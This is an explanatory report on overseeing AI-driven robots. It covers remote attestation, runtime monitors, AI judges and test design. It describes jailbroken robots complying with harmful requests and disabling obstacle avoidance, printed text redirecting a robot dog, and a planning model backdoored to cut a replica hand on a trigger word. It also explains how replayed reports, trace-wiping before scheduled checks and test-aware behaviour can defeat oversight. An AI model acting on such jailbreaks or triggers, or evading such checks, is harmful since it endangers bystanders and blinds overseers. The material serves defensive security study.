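A robot that runs a large AI model may also break its rules because of something a person says to it. Kirschner (2024), in *Researchers Show Robots Can Be Jailbroken to Harm Humans*, reports tests at the University of Pennsylvania on a self-driving model, a wheeled research robot and a Unitree Go2. Most refused direct requests for something harmful, but all three complied every time when the researchers used a program to refine their wording. The AI models tested are more than two years old, so the 100% rate is a poor guide to current ones.

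The researchers also got the Go2 to switch off its obstacle avoidance. This goes beyond a single act of disobedience, because if such a setting stays off after the conversation ends, the user has reprogrammed the robot without editing any files. The AI model could do this only because it had access to the setting, and a separate safety controller can block that access.

A person may be able to redirect a robot without speaking to it. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report from June 2026, describes a demonstration by the security firm VicOne. The firm had trained a robot dog to make a heart sign when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. When researchers placed a printed flyer about combat readiness in front of the picture, the dog raised its fists instead. VicOne sells robot security and trained the dog itself, so the demonstration shows that printed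 text can redirect a robot, but not how often it would redirect a commercial one.

### Owners who silence a warning

One well-documented case of owners defeating a safety limit involves Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes the car but requires an attentive driver. Autopilot warned drivers when it detected no hands on the steering wheel, and a company sold a clip-on device called Autopilot Buddy that silenced the warning. In June 2018 the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, told the seller to stop marketing and selling the device in the United States.

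The regulator's announcement quoted the seller's advertising, which called the product a "nag reduction device". As far as the public record shows, the agency learned of the device from such advertising, not from any car's data. The cars' software was unchanged and the sensor registered hands on the wheel, so a comparison of files would have found nothing wrong. If drivers had made the devices at home, the regulator would have had no sales page to find.

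The regulator sent its letter to the seller, not the drivers. US law forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair businesses from knowingly disabling safety equipment that federal standards require, but it does not cover individual owners. The EU's Machinery Regulation has a similar gap for non-professionals who modify their own machines.

### The evidence each person leaves

Investigators have to look in different places depending on who made the change.

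| Who acted | What probably remains | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Owner removing a limit | A changed setting, or an object attached to a sensor | The log shows a valid password |
| Owner repairing or improving the robot | New parts, new calibration values, receipts | The files fail to match the approved ones, as they would after tampering |
| User persuading the AI model | The conversation and camera images, if the robot keeps them | Every approved file may still match |
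| Intruder | Unfamiliar files or connections | Commands can look like the operator's own |

The traces an intruder leaves depend on what the intruder wanted. NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) describes a flaw through which someone on the same network as a Go2 could plant a program on the robot. The program would survive restarts, and an inspector could find it in the robot's storage. On the Vision 60, an attacker could join the operator's live session unnoticed and give commands without changing any stored rule. The robot would record the movement but perhaps not who ordered it. An intruder who replaced an AI model could also plant a hidden trigger, which changes the robot's behaviour only when a chosen signal appears.

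A robot's acceptance of an update is not always good evidence that the update is genuine. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) records that Unitree robots could accept altered firmware as the manufacturer's. In February, the flaw appeared to affect every model the company sold. An owner could therefore install altered firmware, though according to the record, nobody had published a way to install it without the owner's knowledge.

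An owner who also operates the robot cannot be its only overseer, partly because the owner may be the one who alters it. The warehouse owner who cuts the slowing distance to half a metre gains from faster deliveries, while the staff bear the risk. If the owner also keeps the logs and receives the alarms, the owner decides whether anyone else learns of the change. The tracing log that EU law will require helps only if someone other than the owner reads it.

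Honest owners can miss changes too. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he tried to warn Nottinghamshire police, who were testing a Go2, about the 2025 flaw before he published it, and that they ignored him. *Designed In*, an essay on connected robots, describes a hypothetical company with 300 warehouse robots that receives a routine update from a reputable manufacturer. The update improves grip by 4% in laboratory tests but slows the robots by 12% in certain aisles. The company has no machine learning engineers, no tests that would reveal the slowdown, and no useful way to compare the old network with the new one.

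### Why owners want to modify their robots

*Designed In* argues that owners should be able to verify what software a robot runs, confirm that nobody has altered it remotely without their consent, and operate it offline. Its strongest evidence concerns manufacturers rather than outside intruders. Researchers found that the Go1, an older Unitree robot dog, came with a hidden remote-access service that could expose its cameras and controls. About 1,900 of the dogs were exposed. Another team reported that Unitree's G1 regularly sent audio, video and location data to servers in China without telling its user, and that firmware updates did not stop the transmissions.

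A trustworthy manufacturer may also be taken over. The vacuum maker iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, and its main manufacturer, a Chinese company, took it over. Owners of its vacuums had no say in who would control the updates. An owner with no right to modify a robot depends on whoever holds the manufacturer's keys, even after the company has lost interest in repairs.

Much of what the public knows about robot security, including the Shark flaw, comes from people who took apart machines they had bought. SharkNinja's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now treats good-faith security research as authorised, but a company can withdraw such a policy. Owners may also need to change a robot to protect it. Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree users to disable Bluetooth and isolate their robots' Wi-Fi, and told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." Researchers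 also need to be able to alter robots, since the experiments in which AI agents rewrote robot skills would be impossible on a fully locked machine.

Bystanders are the main reason to lock safety functions even against a robot's owner. Someone who disables the speed limit on a humanoid at home exposes visitors, children and any later buyer to a risk they did not agree to. Owners have a strong claim to decide who repairs their robot, but their claim to decide how fast it may pass other people is much weaker. They may also misjudge the danger, because a limit that has never prevented an accident seems like a nuisance.

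### Locking only the safety functions

The obvious compromise is to lock the safety functions and leave everything else open. The EU's Machinery Regulation will require something close to such a lock, because it prohibits hazardous changes to the settings or rules of safety functions, whether made by an operator or by the machine itself. The warehouse owner could still choose any distance that the manufacturer's risk assessment allows.

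EU law will require locks on robots' safety functions, but it does not yet give most robot owners a matching right to repair the rest. Directive (EU) 2024/1799, the repair directive that member states have had to apply since 31 July 2026, forbids manufacturers of listed consumer goods from using contracts, hardware or software to obstruct repair unless they have a legitimate and objective reason, which could plausibly include safety. The original list does not include humanoids or industrial robots. It includes vacuum cleaners, but only those covered by a 2013 regulation that excludes robot vacuums.

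In the United States, copyright law is the main obstacle to altering a robot's software. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act forbids people to bypass digital locks on software, and the Librarian of Congress grants exceptions every three years. The exceptions of October 2024 allow good-faith security research, and they allow owners of consumer devices to bypass locks for diagnosis, maintenance or repair. Repair means restoring a device to its original specifications or to changes that the manufacturer authorised, so an owner may bypass a lock to fix a household robot's camera but not to remove its speed limit. The repair exception does not cover a warehouse humanoid built for business use. It also does not permit anyone to sell bypass tools, so it is of little use to owners who cannot write their own.

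Some states go further for particular products. Colorado's 2023 law on farm equipment comes close to the compromise. It requires manufacturers to supply owners with parts, tools and software, but does not authorise owners to permanently disable safety warnings.

Whether the compromise works depends on the robot's design. If a separate controller enforces the speed limit, the manufacturer can lock that controller and leave the motion software open. Laflamme's account of the G1 suggests a less favourable design, in which an intruder with full control of one computer could also switch off the safety checks. On a robot like that, anyone allowed to change the general software could also change the safety functions.

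The locked part also tends to grow. The warehouse humanoid slows for people only if its camera, its calibration and its person detector all work, so a strict lock would cover all three. An independent mechanic could then fit a new camera but not calibrate it, so the lock would also protect the manufacturer's repair business. Manufacturers could avoid this by supplying a calibration tool that accepts a new value only after the robot passes a test with a dummy at a measured distance.

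A lock also leaves any flaw in the locked software in place until the manufacturer fixes it, and only half of the robot flaws in the new database have a confirmed fix. An owner should at least be able to disconnect a vulnerable robot from the network and keep using it safely. No software lock would have stopped Autopilot Buddy, which misled a sensor, so overseers also have to watch what the robot does.

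*Designed In* demands that owners be able to verify their robots' software. This is easier to reconcile with a lock, because owners can read a rule without having permission to change it. The manufacturer could let the owner and an inspector check at any time that the distance is still two metres, but require both to approve any value outside the permitted range. The same arrangement could bind the manufacturer, which could otherwise change the distance without telling either of them.

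## Checking a robot's software from outside

Remote attestation is a protocol by which a device proves to an outside party what software it is running. An inspector who wants to know whether the warehouse humanoid still slows down at two metres needs such proof, because an intruder who controls the robot could make it send the approved settings file while it runs on a different one. Attestation can work even when an intruder controls most of the device, as long as one small part remains out of the intruder's reach.

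### The random number and the signature

The usual protocol, which Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), in *Remote Attestation*, describe in a literature review, is a challenge and a response. For the warehouse humanoid it would have four steps:

1. The overseer generates a fresh random number and sends it to the robot.
2. A protected part of the robot, which the rest of its software cannot alter, measures the software by computing hashes of the files.
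3. The protected part signs the measurement and the random number together, using a secret key that never leaves it.
4. The overseer checks the signature and the number, then compares the measurement with the reference value, which is the fingerprint of the approved software.

The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old report. Without it, an intruder could obtain a signed report on Monday, while the robot was still in its approved form, and cut the slowing distance to zero on Tuesday. If the inspector asked for a report on Wednesday, the intruder could send Monday's, which has a genuine signature and the correct measurement. With the number, Monday's report contains, say, 4821, while Wednesday's challenge is 7093. The intruder cannot change the number in the report because the signature covers it as well as the measurement. Real challenges are long enough that they almost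 never repeat.

The overseer also needs to know that the signature comes from this robot and not from another, unaltered one. *SEDAT* (Dave, Wiseman and Safford, 2021) solves this with certificates. The chip's maker certifies the chip's key, and the device's manufacturer certifies which chip it built into which machine.

### One value for many files

A robot loads dozens of programs and files when it starts. Many computers record them with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that holds secret keys and a set of registers. Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ESAU*, give the formula by which a register takes in each new file:

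new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is a hash function, and || means that the chip joins the two values end to end before hashing them. Dave and colleagues describe a start-up sequence in which the computer loads each program, measures it, adds the measurement to the register, and only then runs it. A malicious program therefore cannot stop its own loading from being recorded, and it cannot erase the record afterwards because the start-up registers return to zero only when the machine restarts.

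A toy version with two-digit numbers shows the effect of changing one file. It replaces the real hash function with a simple rule: multiply the old value by 7, add the measurement and keep the last two digits. The altered robot's owner has changed the distance in the settings file from two metres to half a metre.

| File, in loading order | Approved measurement | Register | Altered robot's measurement | Register |
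|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 00 | | 00 |
| Bootloader | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Operating system | 58 | 75 | 58 | 75 |
| Motion software | 12 | 37 | 12 | 37 |
| Person detector | 90 | 49 | 90 | 49 |
| Settings | 46 | 89 | **63** | **06** |
| Prompt | 05 | 28 | 05 | **47** |

The overseer expects 28 and receives a signed 47. To find the cause, the overseer asks for the list of individual measurements, which the robot stores in an ordinary log. If the log is accurate, it shows 63 for the settings file instead of the approved 46. If someone has edited the log to say 46, the overseer will calculate 28 from the log, which doesn't match the signed 47. The log doesn't need separate protection, because checking it against the register reveals any false entry.

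With the toy function, an owner who wanted to hide the change could look for a harmless edit to the prompt that gives it the measurement 86. The register would then return to 28, because 7 × 6 + 86 = 128. A real function must prevent this. With SHA-256, for example, nobody can in practice find such an edit.

The chain covers only the files that the designers chose to measure. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) warns that attestation identifies a model's version only if the model file is among them, and that many deployments leave it out. A humanoid could therefore pass every check on its operating system while running a different person detector. Designers may leave out the model file because large files are slow to hash. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that an ordinary processor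 can take several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model, and they propose hashing it on the graphics chips that run it.

A measurement at start-up doesn't detect later edits to a settings file. Linux has a measurement system that also hashes files while the machine is running, so the overseer can learn of an edit at the next check instead of the next restart.

### Secure boot

Secure boot uses signatures to decide whether software may start. The first code to run is permanently built into the processor. It checks the manufacturer's signature on the next program and refuses to run it if the signature is invalid, and that program checks the one after it. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* documentation for Jetson, a family of small computers for robots and similar machines, describes keys stored in fuses that the manufacturer can write only once. The chain that starts from these fuses ends at the bootloader,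 the program that starts the operating system. Continuing the checks beyond the bootloader requires a second scheme, which developers must enable separately.

Secure boot can block software but doesn't send evidence to anyone. Attestation only sends evidence about the software. *ASSURED* (Asokan, Nyman and colleagues, 2018) contrasts secure boot with authenticated boot, which lets any software run and stores its measurements for a later report. If an intruder installs an unsigned program on the warehouse humanoid, secure boot should stop it from starting. If the intruder instead installs an old version from the manufacturer with a known flaw, its signature is still valid, so the robot would refuse it only if it also rejects outdated versions. An attestation report would show an overseer which version is running.

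The owner's half-metre setting is harder for secure boot to check. The manufacturer signs its software before delivery, and Asokan and colleagues observe that this makes it impractical to verify settings an administrator chooses later. Attestation can cover the settings file, as in the toy example. A robot can use both methods, and the flaw that let Unitree robots accept altered firmware as genuine is a good reason to use both.

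### Where the protected part sits

Designs differ mainly in how they protect the code that does the measuring. Software-only designs have no special hardware and rely on timing, because an infected device has to do extra work to produce the right answer and so responds slightly late. The overseer must know exactly how fast the device should be, and Asokan and colleagues consider the method unsuitable over the internet, where network delays are longer than the extra delay the overseer is looking for. Without timing, a software-only check offers little protection. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, used a small controller that hashes its own firmware, and they acknowledge that firmware under an intruder's control could return the expected hash.

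Hardware-based designs put the keys and registers in a TPM or in an isolated area of the main processor. Hsu and colleagues found TPMs priced at 20 to 80 cents each in lots of 4,000, and NVIDIA offers the same functions in Jetson's firmware, with no separate chip. Cost therefore hardly justifies leaving attestation out of a $14,000 humanoid. Hybrid designs, meant for cheaper parts, keep the measuring code and its key in read-only memory and add a few hard-wired rules about which code may read the key. They would suit a robot's small joint controllers, which can also hold altered software.

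Banks and colleagues report that attestation protocols generally disregard attackers with physical access, because defending against them is infeasible in most settings. But a robot's owner has physical access for years. Attestation is therefore much better at detecting tampering by a remote intruder than by a skilled owner with tools, who might replace the protected chip or feed the robot a false sensor signal without changing any approved file.

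### Correct program, wrong movement

The static checks described so far establish which files are on the robot. According to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026), attestation of installed software gives no guarantee about what the device then computes.

*OAT* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a robotic arm. The arm receives a command to move to a position, reads a sensor to see whether it is ready, and then moves. An attacker who has tampered with the sensor can corrupt the stored position between the command and the movement, so that the arm performs an authorised operation in the wrong place. Because the arm's program is intact, a static check finds nothing, and the arm may report success. A controller that relies on this false report may command other arms to start the next step.

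OAT checks the operation itself in two ways. The first is to track the program's path. OAT records the direction taken at each branch in one bit and combines the program's returns from subroutines into a hash. The overseer traces this record through a map of the program to see whether the path is possible. The second is to check important values, such as the arm's position. When the program legitimately stores the position, OAT keeps a copy in an isolated part of the processor, and when the program later reads the position, OAT compares the two. In the arm's case, the path may look normal, but the position no longer matches the copy, and the signed report shows the corruption.

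The arm is an illustration, but Sun and colleagues tested OAT on five real programs, including a remote movement controller and the motor controller of a rover. They planted flaws in the programs and exploited them, and OAT detected each kind of attack they tried. OAT slowed the programs by 2.7% on average and used less than 10 kilobytes of memory for its measurements. The overseer took 1.89 seconds on average to check a report.

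These programs were small and did one thing at a time, whereas a humanoid runs many large ones at once. Caulfield, Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *SpecCFA*, explain that even simple software can produce path records too large for a small controller to store and send efficiently. They replace parts of the record that the overseer expects with short symbols, which loses no information because the overseer knows what each symbol stands for.

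An investigator can also learn little about a neural network from path records. A person detector carries out almost the same sequence of calculations whether or not it detects the person, so a missed worker leaves no unusual path. A proof of execution, the method in *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference*, is more useful because it shows that a particular function ran to completion on a particular input and produced a particular output. An investigator could use it to confirm that the approved detector received a certain image and reported "no person", but no form of attestation can show whether that result was correct.

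*AttestLLM* (2025) is designed to protect a vendor's language model on a device from theft and unauthorised replacement. It repeats its check as the model generates text, for instance every 50 tokens (short pieces of text), or every 200 to 500 where speed matters more. Repeating the check in this way could show that a robot's model had not been swapped during a shift, but it would not detect a worker persuading the approved model to ignore a rule.

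### What a check costs

Measurements on small computers suggest that regular checks are practical for robots. In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets via Hardware Attestation*, Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026) fitted a TPM to a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot, and required it to pass a challenge before joining the fleet's network.

| Check | Measured cost |
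|---|---|
| Start-up check on a wheeled robot (Gonzales and colleagues) | 314 milliseconds |
| One attestation on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap small computer (Hsu and colleagues) | 529 milliseconds |
| Looking up the latest attestation result (Nikou and colleagues) | 20 milliseconds (median) |
| Checking one operation while it runs (Sun and colleagues) | 2.7% slowdown, under 10 kilobytes |

A robot approaching a person cannot wait half a second for a new report before every step, although that delay is negligible at start-up. It has to rely on a recent report, which gets older as the robot moves. Nikou and colleagues studied this problem using real attestation hardware and a simulated emergency vehicle that requests a green light from a roadside computer. The computer refreshed its evidence every 2 seconds and tolerated gaps of up to 10 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, the warehouse humanoid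 would walk 3 metres in 2 seconds and 15 metres in 10, both more than the distance at which it must slow down.

The simulated vehicle could get a usable answer in 46 of 60 combinations of speed, distance and age of evidence with the 2-second interval, but in only 24 with the 10-second one. Nikou and colleagues' system also distinguishes three reasons for refusing: the evidence shows tampering, the evidence is too old, or the decision came too late. A warehouse would need the same distinction, because if it treated every late report as tampering, a slow Wi-Fi network could stop healthy robots.

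Hsu and colleagues choose a much longer interval between full checks, 30 minutes to an hour. In between, each device checks its own registers every 2 to 5 seconds and reports any change. This saves network traffic, but an intruder who blocks the robot's messages could keep a change from being noticed until the next full check. A fixed timetable also helps the intruders Dave and colleagues describe, who remove all traces of themselves before a check, because they can do this only if they know when it will come. Irregular checks at the same average rate are therefore better.

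### Checking a whole fleet

If an overseer checked 100,000 robots one after another at 529 milliseconds each, a round would take almost 15 hours. Fleet protocols shorten this by arranging the robots in a tree. Each robot checks itself, combines its report with those from the robots below it, and passes the result up, so the overseer receives one compact report. In simulations by Hsu and colleagues, 100,000 devices finished in 1.7 to 3.2 seconds, depending on the shape of the tree. Those times may be too low, because the paper also reports 5.3 seconds for a single path five levels deep, and a tree in which each device has two others below it would need about seventeen levels to hold 100,000.

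A fast check is also of limited use if it covers the wrong files. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) compares 40 fleet protocols, and all but six measure only the memory that holds the program's instructions. Such a protocol could miss the change from two metres to half a metre, because the setting is stored as data. Some of the protocols also return a single yes or no for the whole fleet. If one robot among 300 has changed, the overseer still has to find it, so a list of results is worth the extra network traffic.

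Checking robots at different times leaves another gap. One infected Unitree robot could take over others nearby, and such malware might move from a robot awaiting its check to one that has just passed. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) presents a protocol called TRAIN, which closes most of this gap by starting the measurement on all devices at the same moment.

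*SADAN* (Abera, Gunn and colleagues, 2019) describes how machines can check one another when a fleet has no reliable connection to an overseer. A device that detects something suspicious accuses its neighbour, a randomly chosen jury of devices examines the accused, and the jury sends its verdict to the network. A device that makes a false accusation is then examined too, which discourages an intruder from using accusations to get healthy machines expelled. The voting method tolerates up to three compromised jurors in ten. If an intruder controlled a tenth of a large fleet, a random jury of ten would have four or more compromised members about 1.3% of the time, and larger juries would lower that risk.

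That calculation assumes that intruders take over machines one by one. A warehouse usually buys its robots from one manufacturer, so a malicious update could reach all of them overnight, including the jurors. Juries may be useful for robots that temporarily lose contact, but they cannot replace an overseer outside the fleet.

### A robot with no fixed reference value

Attestation works only if someone knows the correct hash in advance. If the humanoid's person detector keeps learning on board, its weights change every day, and so does their hash. The overseer cannot tell from the new hash whether the detector has improved or has begun to miss crouching workers. Adding each new version to a hash chain would prove the order in which the weights changed, but not that the latest version is safe.

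The simplest solution is to freeze the weights, so that all robots of one model share a reference value again. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) does this for an AI model that consists of a frozen base and an adapter, a smaller set of weights that modifies the base. The system hashes both at start-up, and anyone with the expected fingerprint can confirm that later answers came from that exact model. However, a robot with frozen weights can no longer adapt to its own warehouse. Its memory can also still change, so the note about orange vests would survive unless the manufacturer froze the memory too.

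A manufacturer that wants to keep the benefits of learning can instead test and sign each update. This suits centrally trained fleets like that of Wang and colleagues. Spoczynski and Melara note that every round of fine-tuning requires a new measurement and a new signature, and they use hash trees to reduce the computation needed for the measurement. A hash tree divides the weights into blocks, hashes each block, and combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. If one block among 1,024 changes, the computer rehashes that block and recalculates the ten combinations above it, instead of rehashing every block.

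Testing is the larger burden. If 50 robots each learned separately and updated themselves every night, they would produce 18,250 versions a year. At one hour per test, a single site would need more than two years to test them all. *Attestable Audits* (2025) suggests how an overseer could at least document the results. Its method runs a test on an AI model in a protected environment and issues a signed certificate that ties the model's hash to the result. The overseer could then accept any version certified as passing, instead of relying on one fixed reference value. The certificate is only as reliable as the test. For example, the faulty detector would pass a test that included no crouching workers.

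The remaining option is to keep the safety rules in a component that the learning software cannot modify. The hybrid designs already protect their measuring code the same way, using read-only memory and hardware access rules. In the warehouse humanoid, the safety controller and its two-metre setting would have a permanent reference value, while the software that plans routes and grasps boxes could keep learning. This is probably the best choice for robots that work near people, because an overseer would not have to judge everything the robot learns about boxes.

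Like a lock against owners, this protection has to cover the detector that the controller relies on. The manufacturer would have to freeze the detector as well, or give the controller a sensor that works without machine learning, such as a laser scanner that measures the distance to any object. The manufacturer could then use signed updates for everything outside this protected core.

### Who should hold the keys

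Attestation involves several powers that different people can hold. The holder of the update key can change the robot, the person who sets the reference values decides which changes count as approved, and the person who runs the comparison is the first to learn of a mismatch. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, treats the supplier of reference values and the owner of the checking system as separate roles. A draft in the same series, listed in *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, names manufacturers, distributors and device owners as possible suppliers of reference values.

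| Holder of update key and reference values | What this allows | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Quick fixes and an accurate list of versions | It can loosen a rule and approve its own change |
| Owner | Repairs and offline use, even after the manufacturer has closed | The owner can approve half a metre |
| Independent inspector | A judgement by someone who gains nothing from faster robots | Urgent security fixes wait for the inspector |
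| State | The same check for every brand | One stolen or misused key could affect every robot in the country |

Leaving everything with the manufacturer is easiest but provides the weakest oversight. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), attestation does not protect against a provider who controls the whole attestation system, and AI systems still lack the infrastructure for managing keys. Attestation also does not protect against an owner who has that control. Nikou and colleagues found a similar problem in their own experiment. Their checking program ran on the machine it was checking, so an intruder who had taken over that machine could have suppressed the result. They recommend moving the checker elsewhere.

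Some designs already divide these powers. The system by Hsu and colleagues requires one key from a device's owner and another from the cloud service, so the service's staff cannot use the device without the owner's key. In the design by Asokan and colleagues, the manufacturer and the local operator can both set conditions for an update, and the operator receives proof that the device installed it. For robots, changes to safety functions could also require an inspector's signature, while the manufacturer could still fix a flaw in the Wi-Fi software immediately.

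Reference values are easier to share than update keys, because nobody can change a robot with a reference value. A manufacturer could give the values to an inspector and a public authority, and each could run its own comparisons. All three would still have to trust the maker of the security chip, whose certificate is their only assurance that the signing key is genuine.

People who share a space with a robot could use the same evidence. *DB-PAISA* (Bagayatkar, Kim and Tsudik, 2024) presents a phone app that requests the identity and software state of nearby devices. A protected part of each device replies even if malicious software controls the rest. The system relies on the manufacturer to describe its devices accurately, and a visitor can't tell from a raw software fingerprint whether the software is approved. But if an inspector supplied the list of approved versions, a visitor to the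 warehouse could check whether the humanoid in the aisle was running one of them without asking its owner.

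## Detecting a change from the robot's behaviour

A phone app might confirm that the warehouse humanoid is running approved software, but the humanoid may still fail to slow down at two metres. Dust on a lens, worn brakes, a worker's story about an emergency or printed text like VicOne's flyer can change what the robot does while every file matches its reference value. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes the same weakness to printed text in AI models that control cars and drones. To detect such changes, an overseer has to watch the robot work or test it.

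The fault may also be in the approved software. DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, reports an experiment at Binghamton University with a planning model, which turns a request to cut an apple into steps for a robot. The model contained a hidden trigger. When a request included a particular word, the robot cut a replica of a human hand instead of the apple. If a manufacturer unknowingly delivered such a model and an inspector approved it, the reference value would be the compromised model's fingerprint, and every later comparison would find a match.

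### Checking each action before the robot moves

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a robot's actions while the robot operates. Some monitors only report violations afterwards, while others block or alter an action that would break a rule. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) explains that a blocking monitor acts before the unsafe action happens and does not depend on how the robot's main controller was trained. If the monitor measures the distance to people with its own sensor, it can cap the humanoid's speed whether the command to hurry came from an intruder, a bad update or the note about orange vests.

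In *ROSMonitoring in Action*, Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) built a monitor for ROS 2, a software platform that many robots use. The monitor sits between a program that requests a longer task, such as driving to a shelf, and the program that carries it out. They tested it on a simulated robot with wheels and an arm, under the rule that the robot may drive only while its arm is in a safe position. The monitor blocked requests that broke the rule, without any changes to the robot's own control programs.

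Paltrinieri and Ferrando's monitor can refuse a task before the driving program accepts it. After that, the monitor has to send a cancellation, because blocking the progress reports would hide the robot's movement without stopping it. The monitor in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) checks some conditions before each action and others after it. Once it has halted the robot, it rejects every further action, so the AI model that plans the robot's work cannot override the halt.

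A monitor also needs more than a rule. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what designers should specify for each condition that they monitor. For the warehouse humanoid, the list might look like this:

| What to specify | Example for the two-metre rule |
|---|---|
| The constraint | At most 0.3 metres per second when a person is within two metres |
| The signal and how often it updates | Distance from a laser scanner and measured speed, 20 times a second |
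| The threshold | Two consecutive readings above the limit |
| The response and its deadline | Slow to 0.3 metres per second within 0.2 seconds |
| Who confirms or resolves the event | The shift supervisor |

With these values, the robot may need 0.1 seconds to detect the violation and another 0.2 seconds to slow down. At 1.5 metres per second, it would travel up to 45 centimetres in that time, so the manufacturer would have to start the slow zone more than two metres away.

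Even a monitor backed by a mathematical proof depends on its sensors. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a monitor for robots that work beside people, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The monitor chooses the least restrictive response that the safety policy allows. However, the proofs start from the readings the monitor receives and do not cover how the sensors obtain them. If the sensor wrongly reported an empty aisle, a monitor that followed its policy perfectly would let the humanoid pass a worker at full speed.

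### An AI model as the judge

A monitor relies on rules written in advance, and some harmful plans consist of steps that each look harmless. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, carries the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it. The Binghamton team's defence against such plans, also called PROTEA, uses a large language model to judge them.

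PROTEA first strips the description of the surroundings down to the objects that the plan involves. The judge then examines one step at a time, together with the earlier steps and the current state of those objects. If it classifies the step as harmless, a second request to the model updates that state, for example to record that the cup now contains bleach. If it classifies the step as malicious, the robot stops.

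To test the design, Altaweel and colleagues took 750 harmless household plans from a simulator and inserted 91 types of harmful behaviour, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. In the hardest plans, five or more harmless steps separate the harmful ones. The *PROTEA* project page gives the total as 1,438 plans. The table compares PROTEA with a simpler method, in which the judge reads the whole plan once.

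| Judge | Harmful plans caught, one reading | Correct alarms, one reading | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Correct alarms, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

With these three judges, PROTEA caught about as many harmful plans as a single reading but raised far more false alarms. When they saw one step at a time, they objected to a robot approaching a rubbish bin or discarding clean towels. If the test set contains all 750 harmless plans and 688 harmful ones, Grok-3-mini wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless plans after one reading and about 40% with PROTEA. Three other models caught substantially more harmful plans with PROTEA than with one reading, after which Llama 3.3 70B had caught 78.7%, Mixtral 8x22B 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%.

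These rates do not measure how well PROTEA would detect the hidden trigger, because Altaweel and colleagues tested it on ordinary plans with harm inserted, not on plans from the compromised model. All six judges are also well behind current models, which might catch more harmful plans and raise fewer false alarms. The method assumes that the judge is trustworthy, so a manufacturer shouldn't use the same model to plan and to judge.

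PROTEA is also too slow to control a robot's speed near people, because a plan of ten steps needs up to twenty requests to a large model. It suits plans that the robot can check before or between movements. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) describes the same trade-off for monitors in general. A monitor can stop a dangerous action after every other defence has failed, but the most capable AI supervisors may be too slow for rapid movements, and a cautious monitor may stop the robot so often that it is hard to use.

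### How many trials a test needs

In a scheduled test, an overseer puts the robot in a prepared situation, for example by rolling a dummy into the aisle, and measures what it does. If the owner has set the slowing distance to half a metre, a single trial is enough to detect the change, because the robot approaches the dummy too fast every time.

Intermittent violations are harder to find. If the robot breaks its rule in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For at least a 95% chance of seeing a violation, (1 − p)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

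| Share of trials with a violation | Trials needed | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 6 weeks without a break |

If an inspector runs 299 trials and sees no violation, the inspector can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 1%. A rate just under that may still be too high. In a warehouse with 300 humanoids, each passing people 200 times a day, there are 60,000 passes a day. A violation rate of 0.9% would mean 540 violations a day.

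An operator can divide the trials among robots that run the same software, so 300 robots could complete the 299 trials in minutes. Dividing the trials would reveal a fault in the common software but could easily miss one altered robot, because that robot would run only one trial.

The calculation also covers only the situations tested, so an inspector who uses standing dummies by day learns nothing about how the robot behaves around crouching workers or on the night shift. A hidden trigger is even harder to detect. If the trigger were one word out of 50,000 and the inspector tried words at random, they would need about 150,000 trials for a 95% chance of finding it. There would be 2.5 billion possible two-word triggers. Anyone who alters a robot could also make it behave correctly during a familiar test, so inspectors should vary the time, the place and the dummy.

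### Comparing a model's answers over time

An overseer can ask a robot's AI model the same questions before and after a suspected change and compare the answers. The comparison has to be statistical because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *DiFR* (2025) describes the general approach as a two-sample test, in which the overseer collects answers from a trusted copy and from the suspect model, then calculates whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same source.

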